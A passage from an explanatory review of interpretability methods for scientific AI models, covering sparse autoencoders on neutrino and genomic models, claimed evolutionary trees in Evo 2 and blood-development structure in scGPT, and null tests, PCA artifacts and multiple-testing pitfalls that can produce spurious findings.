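The researchers also altered the events. Adding artificial noise-prone pulses strengthened the third feature and weakened the first, which is more direct evidence for the features' names than a correlation. They then retrained the dictionary three times from different random starting points. Each new dictionary had a counterpart of the first feature, and most of these counterparts passed the same tests. The feature for noise-prone pulses passed only in the original dictionary.

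Finally, the team removed features to see what depended on them. Removing the bright-event feature changed the error in the estimated direction by 0.03 degrees, no more than removing unrelated features did. The team also trained a second final stage on the same summaries to predict the size of that error. Removing the feature raised those predictions by about a third. So whether a model uses a feature can depend on which output one examines.

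The feature was still a poor measure of quality, because it was active in only about 14% of events and could not rank the rest. The second final stage uses the whole summary and ranks events well. The 20% of events with the smallest predicted errors had a median error of 3.2 degrees, compared with 51 degrees for all events. A linear probe did almost as well, at 3.4 degrees.

### Why the outcomes differed

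The two physics studies judged success differently. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues asked whether any features matched particular concepts, and found a handful among 1,024. Most of the others matched nothing they tested. Rosenfeld and Sonnewald asked whether the features as a group were organized like the physics of the flow. The neutrino dictionary would probably have fallen short by that standard too.

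The neutrino concepts were also easier to find. Brightness and the share of noise-prone pulses are simple sums over the input, which anyone can compute without a neural network. One of PolarBERT's original training tasks was to predict the total light from the same summary, so it is unsurprising that the summary represents brightness. No single feature passed the matching test for the neutrino's direction or the shape of an event, which are less obvious properties. Some features did vary with the true direction, and linear probes recovered several measures of shape with an R² of 0.46 to 0.65.

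The form of the data probably mattered too. PolarBERT compresses an event into one summary, whereas a fluid has a value at every point, and its swirls move, merge and change size. Kendiukhov's test was harder in another way, because it concerned a relation between genes rather than a property of a single input. Sparse autoencoders did best in these studies with properties that one can read fairly directly from the input, and they have yet to show comparable success with hidden causes.

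### Recovering features that are known to be there

Nobody has a list of the true features of Evo 2 or Walrus, so we can't measure what share of them an autoencoder finds. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) points out that only synthetic models allow this check. In a synthetic model, researchers choose a set of directions, add up a few of them at random to make artificial representations, and test whether an autoencoder finds those directions.

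Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, placed 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions and made each example from about 20 of them. They gave four types of autoencoder the correct dictionary size and number of active features, which no one would know for a real model. For each true direction, they looked for the closest learned direction.

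When all directions were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three types recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance. In the more realistic test, where some directions were far more common than others, all four types explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the directions and the others only 7–9%, almost all of them among the most common. Those others included BatchTopK, the type used for Evo 2 and PolarBERT. Good reconstruction is therefore poor evidence that the features are right. An autoencoder may also miss features that are rare in the data, and in a genome those could be the ones a biologist is looking for.

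In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built a larger test with 16,384 true features, each a direction in a 768-dimensional space. Some features tend to occur together, and some can occur only when a broader one does, as "golden retriever" implies "dog". They gave the autoencoders only 4,096 features because they assumed that real models also contain more concepts than any dictionary can hold. They scored each learned feature as a detector of the true feature it matched best. The best type of autoencoder reached an average F1 of 0.88, while probes trained with labels on the 4,096 most common features reached 0.974.

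The 0.88 measures how good the learned features are, not how many of the true features they cover, so it can't be compared directly with the 7–9%. With 4,096 learned features for 16,384 true ones, at least three quarters of the true features cannot have a learned feature of their own.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also found that making features occur together more often improved reconstruction but slightly lowered the detection score. This fits earlier findings that autoencoders merge such features, as the penalty in the two-concept example would encourage. A similar effect may explain why the strongest feature in the neutrino result responded to brightness and low noise together, since noisy events in the IceCube data tend to be dim.

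Both tests are easier than real models in one respect, because they are built so that every true feature is a straight direction. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso present theirs as a minimum that any good autoencoder should pass. Neither test includes a quantity that has a value in every input, such as a temperature, or one that a network encodes around a circle, such as a direction of motion. So we still have no recovery rate for the continuous quantities that scientists most often want to measure.

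## Reading evolution and cell development from distances between representations

Researchers use sparse autoencoders to look for a quantity in single directions. Evolutionary distance is a relation between two species, so it may be easier to read from the distance between their representations. Researchers have measured distances between representations of bacteria in Evo 2 and of developing blood cells in scGPT, and in both cases the distances roughly follow the expected pattern. But related bacteria have similar DNA, and cells at neighbouring stages have similar gene activity, so the pattern could appear in a model that has learned nothing about ancestry or development.

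### Two ways of measuring distance in Evo 2

Goodfire described the original result in the post *Finding the Tree of Life in Evo 2*. *(Re)Finding A Phylogenetic Manifold In Evo2* describes the independent attempt, which a small team made in four and a half days on one graphics processor. Both analyses start with one averaged vector of 4,096 numbers per species. The cosine formula's result for two of these vectors does not rise in proportion to the distance between the species on the evolutionary tree, so Goodfire measured distance in two further ways.

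One method builds a graph that links each species to the 27 species whose vectors are closest in angle, and measures the distance between two species as the length of the shortest route along the links. The reasoning is that the vectors lie on a curved surface, or manifold, so a chain of short hops stays closer to the surface than a straight line, which would cut through it.

The other is a learned projection, a linear map from 4,096 numbers to 10. Training adjusts the map until the angle between two projected vectors matches the distance between the two species on the tree. Kendiukhov, who later used the same method on scGPT, writes it as

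z = W(x − b)
d̂ᵢⱼ = β · angle(zᵢ, zⱼ)
loss = |d̂ − d|² + α |W⁺z + b − x|²

Here x is a species' vector, d holds the known tree distances, and W⁺ reverses W as well as possible. The second term of the loss penalizes a projection that discards too much of x. In the independent attempt, this term stayed near 0.002 while the total loss fell from about 6 to about 1, so training fitted the projection almost entirely to the tree distances.

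The graph is the better test of how Evo 2 itself arranges species, because it uses no tree distances. (It is not entirely free of labels, since Goodfire chose layer 24 because probes for taxonomic groups worked best there.) The projection is a probe, so it shows only that tree distance is decodable. *(Re)Finding A Phylogenetic Manifold In Evo2* gives these correlations with tree distance:

| Distance between species | Goodfire | Independent attempt |
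|---|---|---|
| Cosine distance (correlation of ranks) | 0.80 | 0.105 |
| Shortest path in the graph | 0.78 | 0.379 |
| Angle after the learned projection | 0.98, with whole clades held out | 0.504, on the training species |

A correlation of 0.98 means that a straight line accounts for 96% of the variation in tree distance, and a correlation of 0.504 means 25%.

Goodfire held out whole clades, each an ancestor and all its descendants, making up about 20% of the species. This is a much stricter test than holding out species at random. The projection has more than 40,000 weights for about 2,400 species, many of them close relatives. Arcadia Science (2025) recounts the biologist Joseph Felsenstein's argument that related species are not independent data points, and gives an example where treating them as independent changes the apparent statistical power by two orders of magnitude.

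### Why the two attempts disagree

The second team offers several explanations. Its 2,458 species came from three chunks of a public dataset and may have covered the tree less evenly than Goodfire's. With uneven coverage, 27 neighbours may connect the sparse regions badly. An earlier run with fewer species looked somewhat cleaner. Goodfire's post also leaves out details such as the choice of species and the training settings for the projection.

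The team also points out that the two projection scores use different tests. This makes the disagreement worse, because a score on training species should be the better of the two.

The graph and the projection can't fully explain the gap, since plain cosine distance uses neither and shows the largest gap. The cause is probably an earlier step, either the choice of species or how the teams computed the vectors. Until someone finds it, the independent attempt supports the claim that Evo 2's vectors carry some information about ancestry, but not that they give accurate evolutionary distances.

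Text labels in its training data may also have helped Evo 2. In the data for a later phase of training, these labels name each organism's lineage about every 131,000 letters. The second team left the labels out of the inputs it gave Evo 2, but the model could already have learned to associate kinds of DNA with them.

### The objection from similarity

Critics of the result argue that related genomes resemble each other, so distances between their representations would follow the tree anyway. The Jukes–Cantor model, the simplest model of DNA evolution, makes the argument precise. It assumes that only single-letter substitutions occur and that all of them are equally likely. If t substitutions per site separate two species, the expected fraction of sites that differ is

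p = ¾ (1 − e^(−4t/3))

At t = 0.1 about 9% of sites differ, and at t = 1 about 55%. The fraction grows more slowly than t because some sites change more than once, and it levels off at 75% because even unrelated sequences match at a quarter of their sites.

We can represent each species by a vector with four entries per site, one for each letter, with a 1 for the letter present and 0 for the others. The product a · b then counts the sites at which two species agree, and |a| |b| is the total number of sites, so the cosine distance equals p, the fraction of sites that differ. Since p always rises with t, these vectors rank pairs of species correctly by evolutionary distance, apart from chance variation, without any neural network.

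The same example reproduces the curvature. Two species at t = 1 have a cosine distance of 0.55, but the distances along a chain of ten hops of t = 0.1 add up to 0.94, so the summed distance is nearly proportional to t. Shortest paths will therefore straighten the relation for plain sequence data too, if the sample contains enough species in between. A small number of dimensions isn't strong evidence either. A random projection of the plain vectors to 200 numbers would typically preserve the squared distance between two species to within about 10%, and a projection fitted to the tree could do so with fewer numbers.

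The Evo 2 readout averages over thousands of positions, in stretches sampled from different parts of each genome, so it can't compare two genomes site by site. Averaging the plain vectors would leave only the shares of A, C, G and T, which under Jukes–Cantor stay near 25% in every species, whatever its ancestry. *Deep Generative Models for Phylogenetic Inference with Complex Evolutionary Processes* (2026) reports this problem in a network that builds trees. Averaging along the sequence gave nearly identical vectors for different species, which made training very unstable, so the team used similarities between pairs of sequences instead.

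Real genomes, however, differ in composition. G and C make up about 30% of the letters in some bacteria and about 70% in others, and the averaged plain vectors of two such species have a cosine distance of 0.28. Close relatives usually have similar shares of G and C. Species also differ in how often they use particular short DNA words, partly because they prefer different three-letter codes for the same protein building block, and relatives tend to share these preferences. Koilakos, Provatas and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating DNA words and their distributions across the tree of life*, analysed word frequencies in more than 225,000 genome assemblies and describe them as a product of fundamental biological processes. Goodfire's post tries to separate ancestry from sequence similarity, but critics reply that its method does not control for genome-wide properties like these.

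If the goal is only to measure evolutionary distance, sequence similarity is a legitimate basis, and conventional methods use it too. Base composition is a poor basis because it doesn't determine a species' place on the tree. Two unrelated bacteria can have the same share of G and C, so a readout based on composition would place them too close together while still correlating well with the tree overall.

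### How much is composition?

Civale, Bagdanov and Magi (2026), in *What DNA Foundation Models Learn Beyond Sequence Composition*, tested how much DNA models add to word counts. For 57 tasks, such as recognizing promoters, they counted all 4,096 possible six-letter words in each sequence and gave the frequencies to a classifier. The classifier did better with these frequencies than with averaged vectors from the 1-billion-parameter Evo 2 on 52 of the tasks. On 48 tasks, it did worse with both the frequencies and the vectors than with the frequencies alone.

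But a linear map from the word frequencies explained little of the variation in Evo 2's vectors (a median R² of 0.17, compared with 0.75 for another model, HyenaDNA). So the vectors contain more than word frequencies, although the additional information didn't help with these tasks. These results don't settle the dispute about the tree, because Civale and colleagues used the last layer of a small Evo 2 on short sequences, and the tasks did not involve ancestry. They do show that the tree readout needs a word-frequency baseline, which the independent attempt doesn't report.

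Civale and colleagues also describe a control that could be used to test the tree result. It shuffles each sequence while keeping the exact count of every six-letter word. If distances between shuffled genomes matched the tree as well as distances between the original genomes, word frequencies would be enough to explain the result. Civale and colleagues applied the procedure to three other models. The strongest, NTv3, lost accuracy on 53 of the 57 tasks even after they retrained the classifier on shuffled sequences, so it had relied partly on letter order that the word counts don't capture. They report no such result for Evo 2.

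Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks* still states the finding broadly, saying that in a genomic model "the entire tree of life lies on a complex manifold". But the published figures cover some 2,400 species of bacteria.

### From distances to trees

A tree can be badly wrong even when the distances used to build it correlate with the true distances at 0.98. Suppose 100 species fall into two groups of 50. Distances range evenly from 0.5 to 1.5 within a group and from 2.5 to 3.5 between groups. A readout that shows only whether two species belong to the same group would correlate with the true distances at 0.96, although it contains no information about relationships within either group. The reference tree is also only an estimate, so where the readout and the tree disagree, either could be wrong.

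A more demanding test is to build a tree from the readout and compare its branches with a reference. Ektefaie, Shen and colleagues (2025) did this for seven protein models and Evo 2 in *Evolutionary Reasoning Does Not Arise in Standard Usage of Protein Language Models*, the final version of the benchmark first published as *Sequence Modeling Is Not Evolutionary Reasoning*. They measured the straight-line distance between each model's vectors for every pair of proteins, then used neighbour joining, a standard method, to turn the table of distances into a tree.

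Each internal branch of a tree splits the proteins into two groups. The score is the share of splits that appear in only one of the two trees, so 0 means that all splits match and 1 means that none do. The benchmark has 1,533 trees from published studies (TreeBase) and 9,586 trees of gene families (TreeFam).

| Method | Error on TreeBase | Error on TreeFam |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence alignment and conventional tree building | 0.65 | 0.32 |
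| Phyla, trained for the task | 0.73 | 0.58 |
| Hamming distance (share of positions that differ) | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| ProGen2-Large | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| ESM2 (650 million parameters) | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| ESM3 | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| Evo 2 (7 billion parameters) | 0.84 | 0.84 |

All seven protein models did worse than Hamming distance on TreeBase, but six of the seven did better on TreeFam. Ektefaie and colleagues' conclusion that existing models fail to outperform Hamming distance is therefore true only on TreeBase. The TreeFam result shows that the six models' vectors contain something about ancestry that a crude comparison of letters misses. The conventional method did far better than all the models, though the reference trees probably favour it to some extent, since biologists usually build such trees from alignments. Evo 2's result on this benchmark has little bearing on the bacterial tree, because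 the benchmark uses single proteins and Evo 2 was trained on DNA.

Phyla, the team's own model, has only 24 million parameters and takes in many proteins at once. Its training uses groups of four proteins, which can be divided into two pairs in three ways. On a true tree, the correct division has the smallest sum of distances within the pairs. Training rewards Phyla for arranging its vectors so that the same division has the smallest sum. This training task made a large difference. When the team trained the same network on masked prediction instead, its error rose to 0.83 on TreeBase and 0.79 on TreeFam.

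The true distances for this training came from aligning related proteins and counting the positions at which they match. Training on distances from actual trees instead brought no significant gain. So Phyla beat the other models by learning to estimate sequence similarity without an alignment, which fits the critics' view that similarity provides most of what a readout needs.

The poor scores of protein models may also depend on the readout. In *Multiple versus pairwise sequence alignments for protein phylogenetics using foundation models*, Alibutud and Kumar used attention, the weights with which a network combines information from different positions, instead of the vectors. One of their models takes a whole alignment as input and has 144 attention heads, units that each compute their own weights. For each of 20 proteins, they built a separate tree from each head for four mammals, including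 humans and macaques. On average, 58% of the heads gave the correct tree, and the correct tree was the most common one for every protein. Guessing would succeed a third of the time, since four species allow only three branching patterns.

A small version of ESM2 did even better, although it processes one protein at a time. Alibutud and Kumar aligned each pair of proteins and correlated the attention weights at matching positions. The early layers gave much more accurate trees. This again suggests that the trees reflect sequence similarity, because early layers are closest to the raw sequence and the alignments had already matched the positions. They also mention earlier work that found strong correlations between Hamming distance and many attention weights in the alignment-based model.

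### A simulation that would separate ancestry from composition

In real bacteria, ancestry and composition vary together. A simulation can pull them apart:

1. Draw a random tree, which serves as the ground truth.
2. Draw a second, unrelated tree for the same species and let the share of G and C evolve along it, so that each species gets its own target.
3. Evolve DNA along the first tree, and on the branch leading to each species favour substitutions that move it towards its target.
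4. Compute distances from Evo 2's vectors exactly as for real bacteria, and correlate them with both trees.

If the readout mainly measures composition, its distances will follow the second tree. If the distances follow the first tree, some trace of shared descent survives the averaging. Short-word frequencies can also carry part of that trace, because relatives inherit the same words. Evo 2's vectors would therefore have to beat a word-frequency baseline on the same sequences.

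Much of the software already exists. *Hyperbolic Genome Embeddings* (2025) uses ETE to generate random trees and Pyvolve to simulate DNA evolution along them, with a separate rate for each kind of substitution. The standard form of this substitution model gives all species the same expected DNA composition, so the third step needs an extension. A negative result would be hard to interpret if the simulated DNA looked nothing like the genomes in Evo 2's training data. Starting from a real genome and rejecting mutations that break its genes would help.

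Neither Goodfire's figures nor those of the independent attempt come from such a test, but Lamanna, Mowlaei and colleagues (2026) ran a related one on proteins in *Learning Deep Phylogeny Through Epistasis-Aware Geometry*. They simulated protein sequences evolving along random trees. Whether the simulation accepted a mutation depended on the rest of the protein, as in nature. They trained two variational autoencoders on the resulting sequences, one with a flat latent space and one with a hyperbolic space, where volume grows exponentially with distance from the centre, as the number of branches does in a tree. They then built trees from the distances between latent vectors.

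The two models generated equally realistic proteins, but only the hyperbolic one recovered the tree well. It had lower error than conventional maximum-likelihood inference on four of five measures. So generating realistic data is not evidence that distances in a model's latent space follow ancestry. It was possible to tell which of the two geometries to trust only because the tree was known.

This success doesn't show that latent distances reflect ancestry on their own. Lamanna and colleagues added a term to the training loss that ties latent distance to the share of differing positions, and the hyperbolic trees use a mixture of latent distance and that same share. The conventional method was also at a disadvantage because it assumes that positions change independently, which they did not in the simulation. Still, the flat model had the same training term and did not gain comparably from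 the mixture, so the hyperbolic geometry did contribute to the result.

### Blood-cell development in scGPT

Stem cells in the bone marrow develop through intermediate stages into red cells, T cells, monocytes and other blood cells, so blood development also forms a tree. In *Discovery of a Hematopoietic Manifold in scGPT*, Kendiukhov looked for this tree in scGPT, one of the two single-cell models in the atlas of sparse features. An automated search rejected dozens of other candidate structures before the tree passed the search's preset thresholds, and Kendiukhov then investigated it by hand.

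The method has three stages:

1. Take the matrices with which scGPT's attention heads transform their inputs, and average them over the early, middle and late layers. Apply all three averages to a cell's 1,200 gene values and record the differences between successive results, which gives 2,400 numbers.
2. Project these to ten numbers with the same kind of learned projection as in Evo 2. The target distances come from a chart of blood development, for instance the number of steps between two cell types.
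3. Fit a small probe on the ten numbers for each task, such as naming the cell type.

Because the projection is trained on the chart, its output should resemble the chart, so the evidence has to come from data outside the training set. On a panel of 564,253 other cells, the correlation between projected distance and chart distance was 0.60 for held-out donors and 0.45 for held-out branches of the tree. With the projection frozen, it was 0.50 on a separate panel of immune cells. On a small panel of lung cells, it was 0.69 for held-out donors but only 0.06 for held-out branches, so the method again failed on unfamiliar parts of the tree despite a good overall correlation.

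Kendiukhov then compared the ten numbers with standard tools on held-out donors. The comparison included Palantir, which orders cells along developmental paths; scVI, a variational autoencoder for single cells; principal component analysis (PCA); and the raw gene values.

| Task | Ten numbers from scGPT | Best competitor |
|---|---|---|
| Ordering cells by stage (rank correlation, ignoring sign) | 0.439 | 0.331 (Palantir) |
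| Telling two kinds of T cell apart (AUROC) | 0.867 | 0.849 (scVI) |
| Telling monocytes from macrophages (AUROC) | 0.951 | 0.947 (diffusion pseudotime) |
| Naming the branch (balanced accuracy) | 0.828 | 0.826 (raw gene values) |
| Naming the stage (balanced accuracy) | 0.552 | 0.567 (raw gene values) |
| Naming the branch (macro-F1) | 0.584 | 0.621 (Palantir) |
| Naming the stage (macro-F1) | 0.216 | 0.242 (Palantir) |

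Balanced accuracy and macro-F1 both give rare cell types the same weight as common ones, but macro-F1 also penalizes false positives. When Kendiukhov ran standard programs that look for branches without using labels, they did no better with the ten numbers than with raw gene values, and sometimes did worse.

The projection's clear win is in ordering cells, but the comparison is uneven because the projection was trained on the same kind of chart that supplies the correct order in this test. Tools like Palantir and PCA were not given chart distances. Even so, training on the chart does not guarantee success. An earlier version of the projection, which Kendiukhov trained on averages of many cells, scored only 0.235, below PCA.

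It is also unclear how much scGPT contributes. The first two stages only multiply and subtract, so together they are a single linear map from 1,200 gene values to ten numbers. The same projection trained directly on the gene values could in principle find the same map. The main benchmark doesn't include that comparison, which would show whether scGPT's matrices lead training to a map that works better on new donors. Kendiukhov trained a small neural network on the raw gene values. It was better than the scGPT version at classifying cells by developmental stage (0.504 against 0.468 in that experiment) but worse at telling T cells apart (0.827 against 0.856), so the matrices may help with fine distinctions.

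The benchmark's p-values are extremely small, but they were calculated by counting 88 ways of dividing the data as separate trials, and only 15 different donors appear in the test sets. Kendiukhov acknowledges this, and that no true scale of development exists for these cells. The chart counts steps between named stages, and one step may involve far more change in a cell than another. A simulation in which cells develop along a known tree would supply such a scale and let researchers vary other properties, such as how fast the cells divide, independently of their stage.

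## Structure that comes from the analysis and not from the process

A simulated tree can show that a readout follows the wrong quantity, but it doesn't explain where the convincing pattern came from. The analysis itself often produced that pattern. Researchers can check this with a null test, in which they repeat the whole analysis on data or a network that lacks the structure and see whether the structure appears anyway.

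In a famous null test from brain imaging, Bennett and colleagues in 2009 put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and ran a standard analysis, which found spots in the salmon's brain that predicted the emotional situations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects similar cases from research on neural networks.

### Untrained networks

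Kutluozen and colleagues decoded two hidden variables almost perfectly from a random, untrained network. Random layers scramble the input's information without necessarily destroying it, so a good probe score may not be a result of training.

Sparse autoencoders have the same problem. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on the Pythia language models and on copies with random weights. A language model wrote an explanation of each feature, then used the explanation to judge whether the feature was active on marked words in new text. In the largest model they tested, with 6.9 billion parameters, the AUROC of these judgments overlapped across layers for the trained and random networks. It fell to near chance only in a control that gave each word a new random vector every time it appeared.

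The control suggests that if a word always has the same vector, even a random network yields features that are active on that one word, and these are easy to explain. Features in the random networks stayed tied to one or a few words at every depth, while features in later layers of the trained networks were active on a wider range of words. The average score didn't reflect this difference.

The overlap is not universal. The random networks scored relatively low in the smaller Pythia models, and Heap and colleagues cite earlier studies of one-layer networks and of chess in which trained networks did clearly better than random ones. They suggest that rare words in language match rare concepts, whereas a useful chess concept need not be rare. It isn't obvious whether genomes and cells are more like language or chess in this respect, so models of them need their own comparison with untrained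 networks.

Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained language model and randomized part of the autoencoder instead:

| Test | Fully trained autoencoder | Partly random autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Quality of explanations | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting concepts with few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing the model's output | 0.72 | 0.73 |

These scores aren't enough to show that an autoencoder has found the right features. But one of the baselines is less random than it sounds. Training can move each direction as long as its cosine similarity to its random starting point stays at 0.8 or more. Since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, training can still change a direction considerably, giving it a similarity of up to 0.6 with any direction at right angles to its start.

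*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns the comparison into a significance test. The researcher applies the same method to B randomized networks and computes

p = (1 + number of randomized networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

With 100 randomized networks, the smallest possible p is about 0.01. The team tested probes on BERT, an older language model. Probes for the sentiment of film reviews did better than chance at every layer, but none did significantly better than the same probes on randomized networks. The gap between trained and randomized networks widened in later layers, so this result doesn't prove that training added nothing. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did significantly better than the same probes on randomized networks.

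The team also predicted the latitude and longitude of places from Pythia-160M's representations of their names. This time they kept the trained word vectors and randomized only the layers after them. The word vectors alone gave an R² of about 0.45, and passing them through random layers lowered it to about 0.38. The trained layers eventually did better than the random ones by far more than chance would explain, but much of the geographic information was already in the word vectors.

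### Waves and horseshoes

Principal component analysis can also produce structure that looks like a discovery. From 1978 on, Cavalli-Sforza and colleagues used it to draw maps of human genetic variation and interpreted the gradients and waves on these maps as traces of particular migrations.

In *Interpreting principal components analyses of spatial population genetic variation*, Novembre and Stephens (2008) simulated a square habitat without such migration. Populations on a grid exchanged migrants at a constant rate. In ten independent runs, the first two components were perpendicular gradients, the third was typically a saddle and the fourth a mound.

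These shapes follow from the way similarity declines with distance. Suppose n populations are evenly spaced along a line and the covariance between populations i and j is ρ^|i−j|, with ρ between 0 and 1. For large n, the components are approximately cosine waves:

component k at position i ≈ cos(kθ), with θ = π(i − ½)/n

The first component changes steadily from one end to the other. The second is high at both ends and low in the middle. Because cos 2θ = 2 cos²θ − 1, plotting the second against the first gives a parabola, often called a horseshoe.

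Components can pass a significance test without each reflecting a separate historical event. In a simulation of 100 populations arranged in a line with uniform migration, a standard test found 12 of 49 components significant. They reflected real variation in the data, but none came from an event of its own. *A Genealogical Interpretation of Principal Components Analysis* (McVean, 2009) showed that the positions of genomes in a plot of the components follow from the average time since each pair last shared an ancestor. The positions therefore have a genealogical meaning, but two histories with the same average times give the same plot.

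Even when a migration did happen, its direction is easy to misread from the gradients. *Simulation of Molecular Data under Diverse Evolutionary Scenarios* describes simulations of farmers spreading across Europe in which the gradients often ran perpendicular to the expansion.

Horseshoes also appear in single-cell data. *Systematic analysis on the horse-shoe-like effect in PCA plots of scRNA-seq data* reports that the shape disappears in simulated data made of separate blocks of cells, and concludes that it is meaningful. This is compatible with Novembre and Stephens' result. A horseshoe is evidence that the cells have a gradual order, but not that a second biological process produces the second axis. For example, in real data from greenish warblers, which live in a ring around the Tibetan plateau, Novembre and Stephens found that the first component followed a bird's position along the ring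 and the second its distance from the middle.

The right null test is a simulation in which similarity declines with distance at the same rate but no special event occurs. Frichot, Schoville and colleagues (2012), in *Correcting Principal Component Maps for Effects of Spatial Autocorrelation*, instead built a model of the spatial correlation into the analysis. The same caution applies to a network's vectors for successive video frames. If the similarity between vectors depends only on the time between frames, the principal components will be waves whatever the video shows.

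### The best of many tries

Suppose a researcher tests each of a cell model's 96 attention heads for a link to gene regulation, and accepts any result that chance would produce less than 5% of the time. If no head has such a link, the researcher should expect 96 × 0.05 = 4.8 false positives. If the tests are independent, the probability of at least one is 1 − 0.95⁹⁶, or about 99%. The larger version of Geneformer examined in *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (2026) has 18 layers with 18 heads each, so chance alone would produce about 16 false positives.

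The salmon result came from this error. The usual remedy is to correct for the number of tests. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by that number, so each head would need p below 0.05/96, or about 0.0005. This keeps the chance of even one false hit below 5%, but it can miss weak effects. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which

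p₍ₖ₎ ≤ (k/96) × 0.05

and accepts the k smallest. For independent tests, on average at most 5% of the accepted results are then false.

A correction for multiple testing covers only the tests that the researcher counted. A researcher who tries 32 layers, three ways of averaging and four measures of distance has 384 versions of one analysis, and may report only the best. Pre-registration prevents this by having the researcher write down the layer, the score and the threshold for success before seeing the results.

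A fresh test set helps when the search has already happened. If an average of 4.8 heads pass by chance, an average of only 0.24 will also pass a second test at the 5% level. The new data must be independent of the old, which for cell models usually means data from new donors. The researcher can use the new data only once, because choosing again after seeing the result restarts the search.

Some scores are themselves the result of a search. One score in the single-cell evaluation divides cells into clusters, correlates a regulator with its target in each cluster and keeps the largest correlation. With ten equally large clusters of noise, the largest correlation is typically about 1.5 standard deviations above zero, so the null test also has to take the largest correlation across clusters.

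### Laboratories and other nuisance factors

Some false readings survive both correction and new data because they rest on a real pattern. Suppose 80% of the diseased samples and 20% of the healthy ones come from laboratory A, and the rest come from laboratory B. A probe that detects only the laboratory will classify 80% of the samples correctly. Shuffling the disease labels within each laboratory reveals the problem, because the probe still scores 80%. Shuffling them across all samples doesn't, because that also breaks the link between disease and laboratory. Base composition can cause the same problem in comparisons of genomes.

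Shuffling within groups requires knowing the nuisance factor. Steiner, Arango-Argoty and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Multimodal Predictions Biologically Supported?*, present a method called DECAT that does not. It examines models trained on two kinds of measurement from the same tumour, such as microscope slides and RNA, and sorts the signal behind a prediction into four types:

- biology visible in both measurements;
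- biology visible in only one;
- a spurious signal, such as a batch effect;
- no signal.

DECAT can also return "indeterminate". It tests for a spurious signal by checking whether the prediction behaves the same way in two outside groups of patients.

The team tested DECAT with a simulator that plants these signals. Each measurement is a weighted sum of random variables for shared biology, biology specific to that measurement, and batch effects, plus noise. The simulator makes the outcome depend on whichever variables the team selects, and shifts the batch effect by different amounts in the outside groups.

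With 1,000 samples for evaluation, DECAT correctly reported "no signal" in 94–97% of cases. When batch effects accounted for at least half of the variation in the outcome, it identified them in only 58–83% of cases for some types of model and 23–45% for others.

The worst errors involved models that give each measurement a single vector, without separating its shared and specific parts. For one such model, DECAT's rate of wrongly reporting shared biology rose from near zero with 50 samples to 22% with 1,000. More data made the predictive signal easier to detect but didn't help identify its source. For models that separate the parts, the rate stayed near zero, mostly because DECAT returned "indeterminate".

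Steiner and colleagues then applied DECAT to almost 9,000 real cancer patients. One model appeared to predict from slides whether a tumour had many mutations. DECAT flagged this prediction as unstable without using cancer type. When the team compared only patients with the same type of cancer, the AUROC fell by 0.24. The model had relied heavily on differences between cancer types, and different types also tended to come from different hospitals.

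DECAT can detect a nuisance factor only if the factor differs between the two outside groups. When the simulated groups differed in some other way, its detection rate for batch effects fell to 4–5%. DECAT also identified only 5–20% of spurious signals that came from a proxy, a variable that merely accompanies the relevant biology.

### A good fit with the wrong mechanism

A model can also reproduce its data closely by a different mechanism from the one that generated them. Neuroscientists often fit a small network to recordings of a brain circuit and then study the network in place of the circuit. Qian, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2024), in *Partial observation can induce mechanistic mismatches in data-constrained models of neural dynamics*, tested this practice on two simulated circuits that add up an input over time:

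- In a line attractor, one pattern of activity sustains itself, so it can hold a value for a long time.
- In a feedforward chain, each pattern passes the signal to the next and then fades, so the memory lasts only as long as the chain.

The researchers recorded 5% of the neurons in each of the two circuits and fitted a model with five hidden variables to each recording. Both models fit well, but in both, the longest time constant (the time a pattern takes to fade) was more than 64 times the next longest. Researchers normally take such a gap as a sign of a line attractor, but the chain circuit has no such slow pattern. A model with only five variables can't form a long chain, so it can produce a long memory only with a pattern that sustains itself.

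The formula that Qian and colleagues derive for simple networks driven by noise shows how this happens. Take two neurons with the same time constant τ, of which neuron 1 drives neuron 2 with strength b and neither excites itself. If an experimenter records only neuron 2, for an unlimited time, the fitted strength of its self-excitation is

a = b² / (b² + 2)

The true value is 0. With b = 4, a is 0.89, and the apparent time constant is τ/(1 − a) = 9τ. The model represents the unseen neuron's influence as neuron 2's influence on itself, and a longer recording doesn't correct this. But the fitted models showed no false attractors when the connections between neurons were symmetric, as in the line attractor.

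*Latent computing by biological neural networks* (2025) finds that a reconstruction from very few neurons can differ greatly from the true dynamics even when the equations are known, and recommends large recordings. Knowing which connections exist can also help. In *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (2026), an unconstrained model of a simulated zebrafish circuit relied on false feedback within one group of neurons. A model given the connections from another group, but not their strengths, recovered the right mechanism.

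Qian and colleagues recommend disturbing the circuit directly, because a push along a line attractor persists, whereas a push to the last pattern in a chain soon fades. *Identifying Neural Dynamics Using Nonlinear Interventional State Space Models* (2026) develops this approach for electrical stimulation of the human brain. It gives conditions under which the data determine the hidden state up to an affine map, even after researchers discard the channels that the stimulation saturates. An affine map doesn't change time constants, so this would be enough to recognize a line attractor. But the remaining channels must still determine the hidden state, and in a sparse recording they may not.

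Recording too few neurons isn't the only cause. Zang, Hao and Cai (2026), in *Retracing Hodgkin and Huxley*, simulated a single nerve cell with the standard Hodgkin–Huxley equations. Their networks learned from current and voltage only. The researchers then decoded m, a hidden variable that helps to control the sodium current and obeys

dm/dt = (m∞(V) − m) / τₘ(V)

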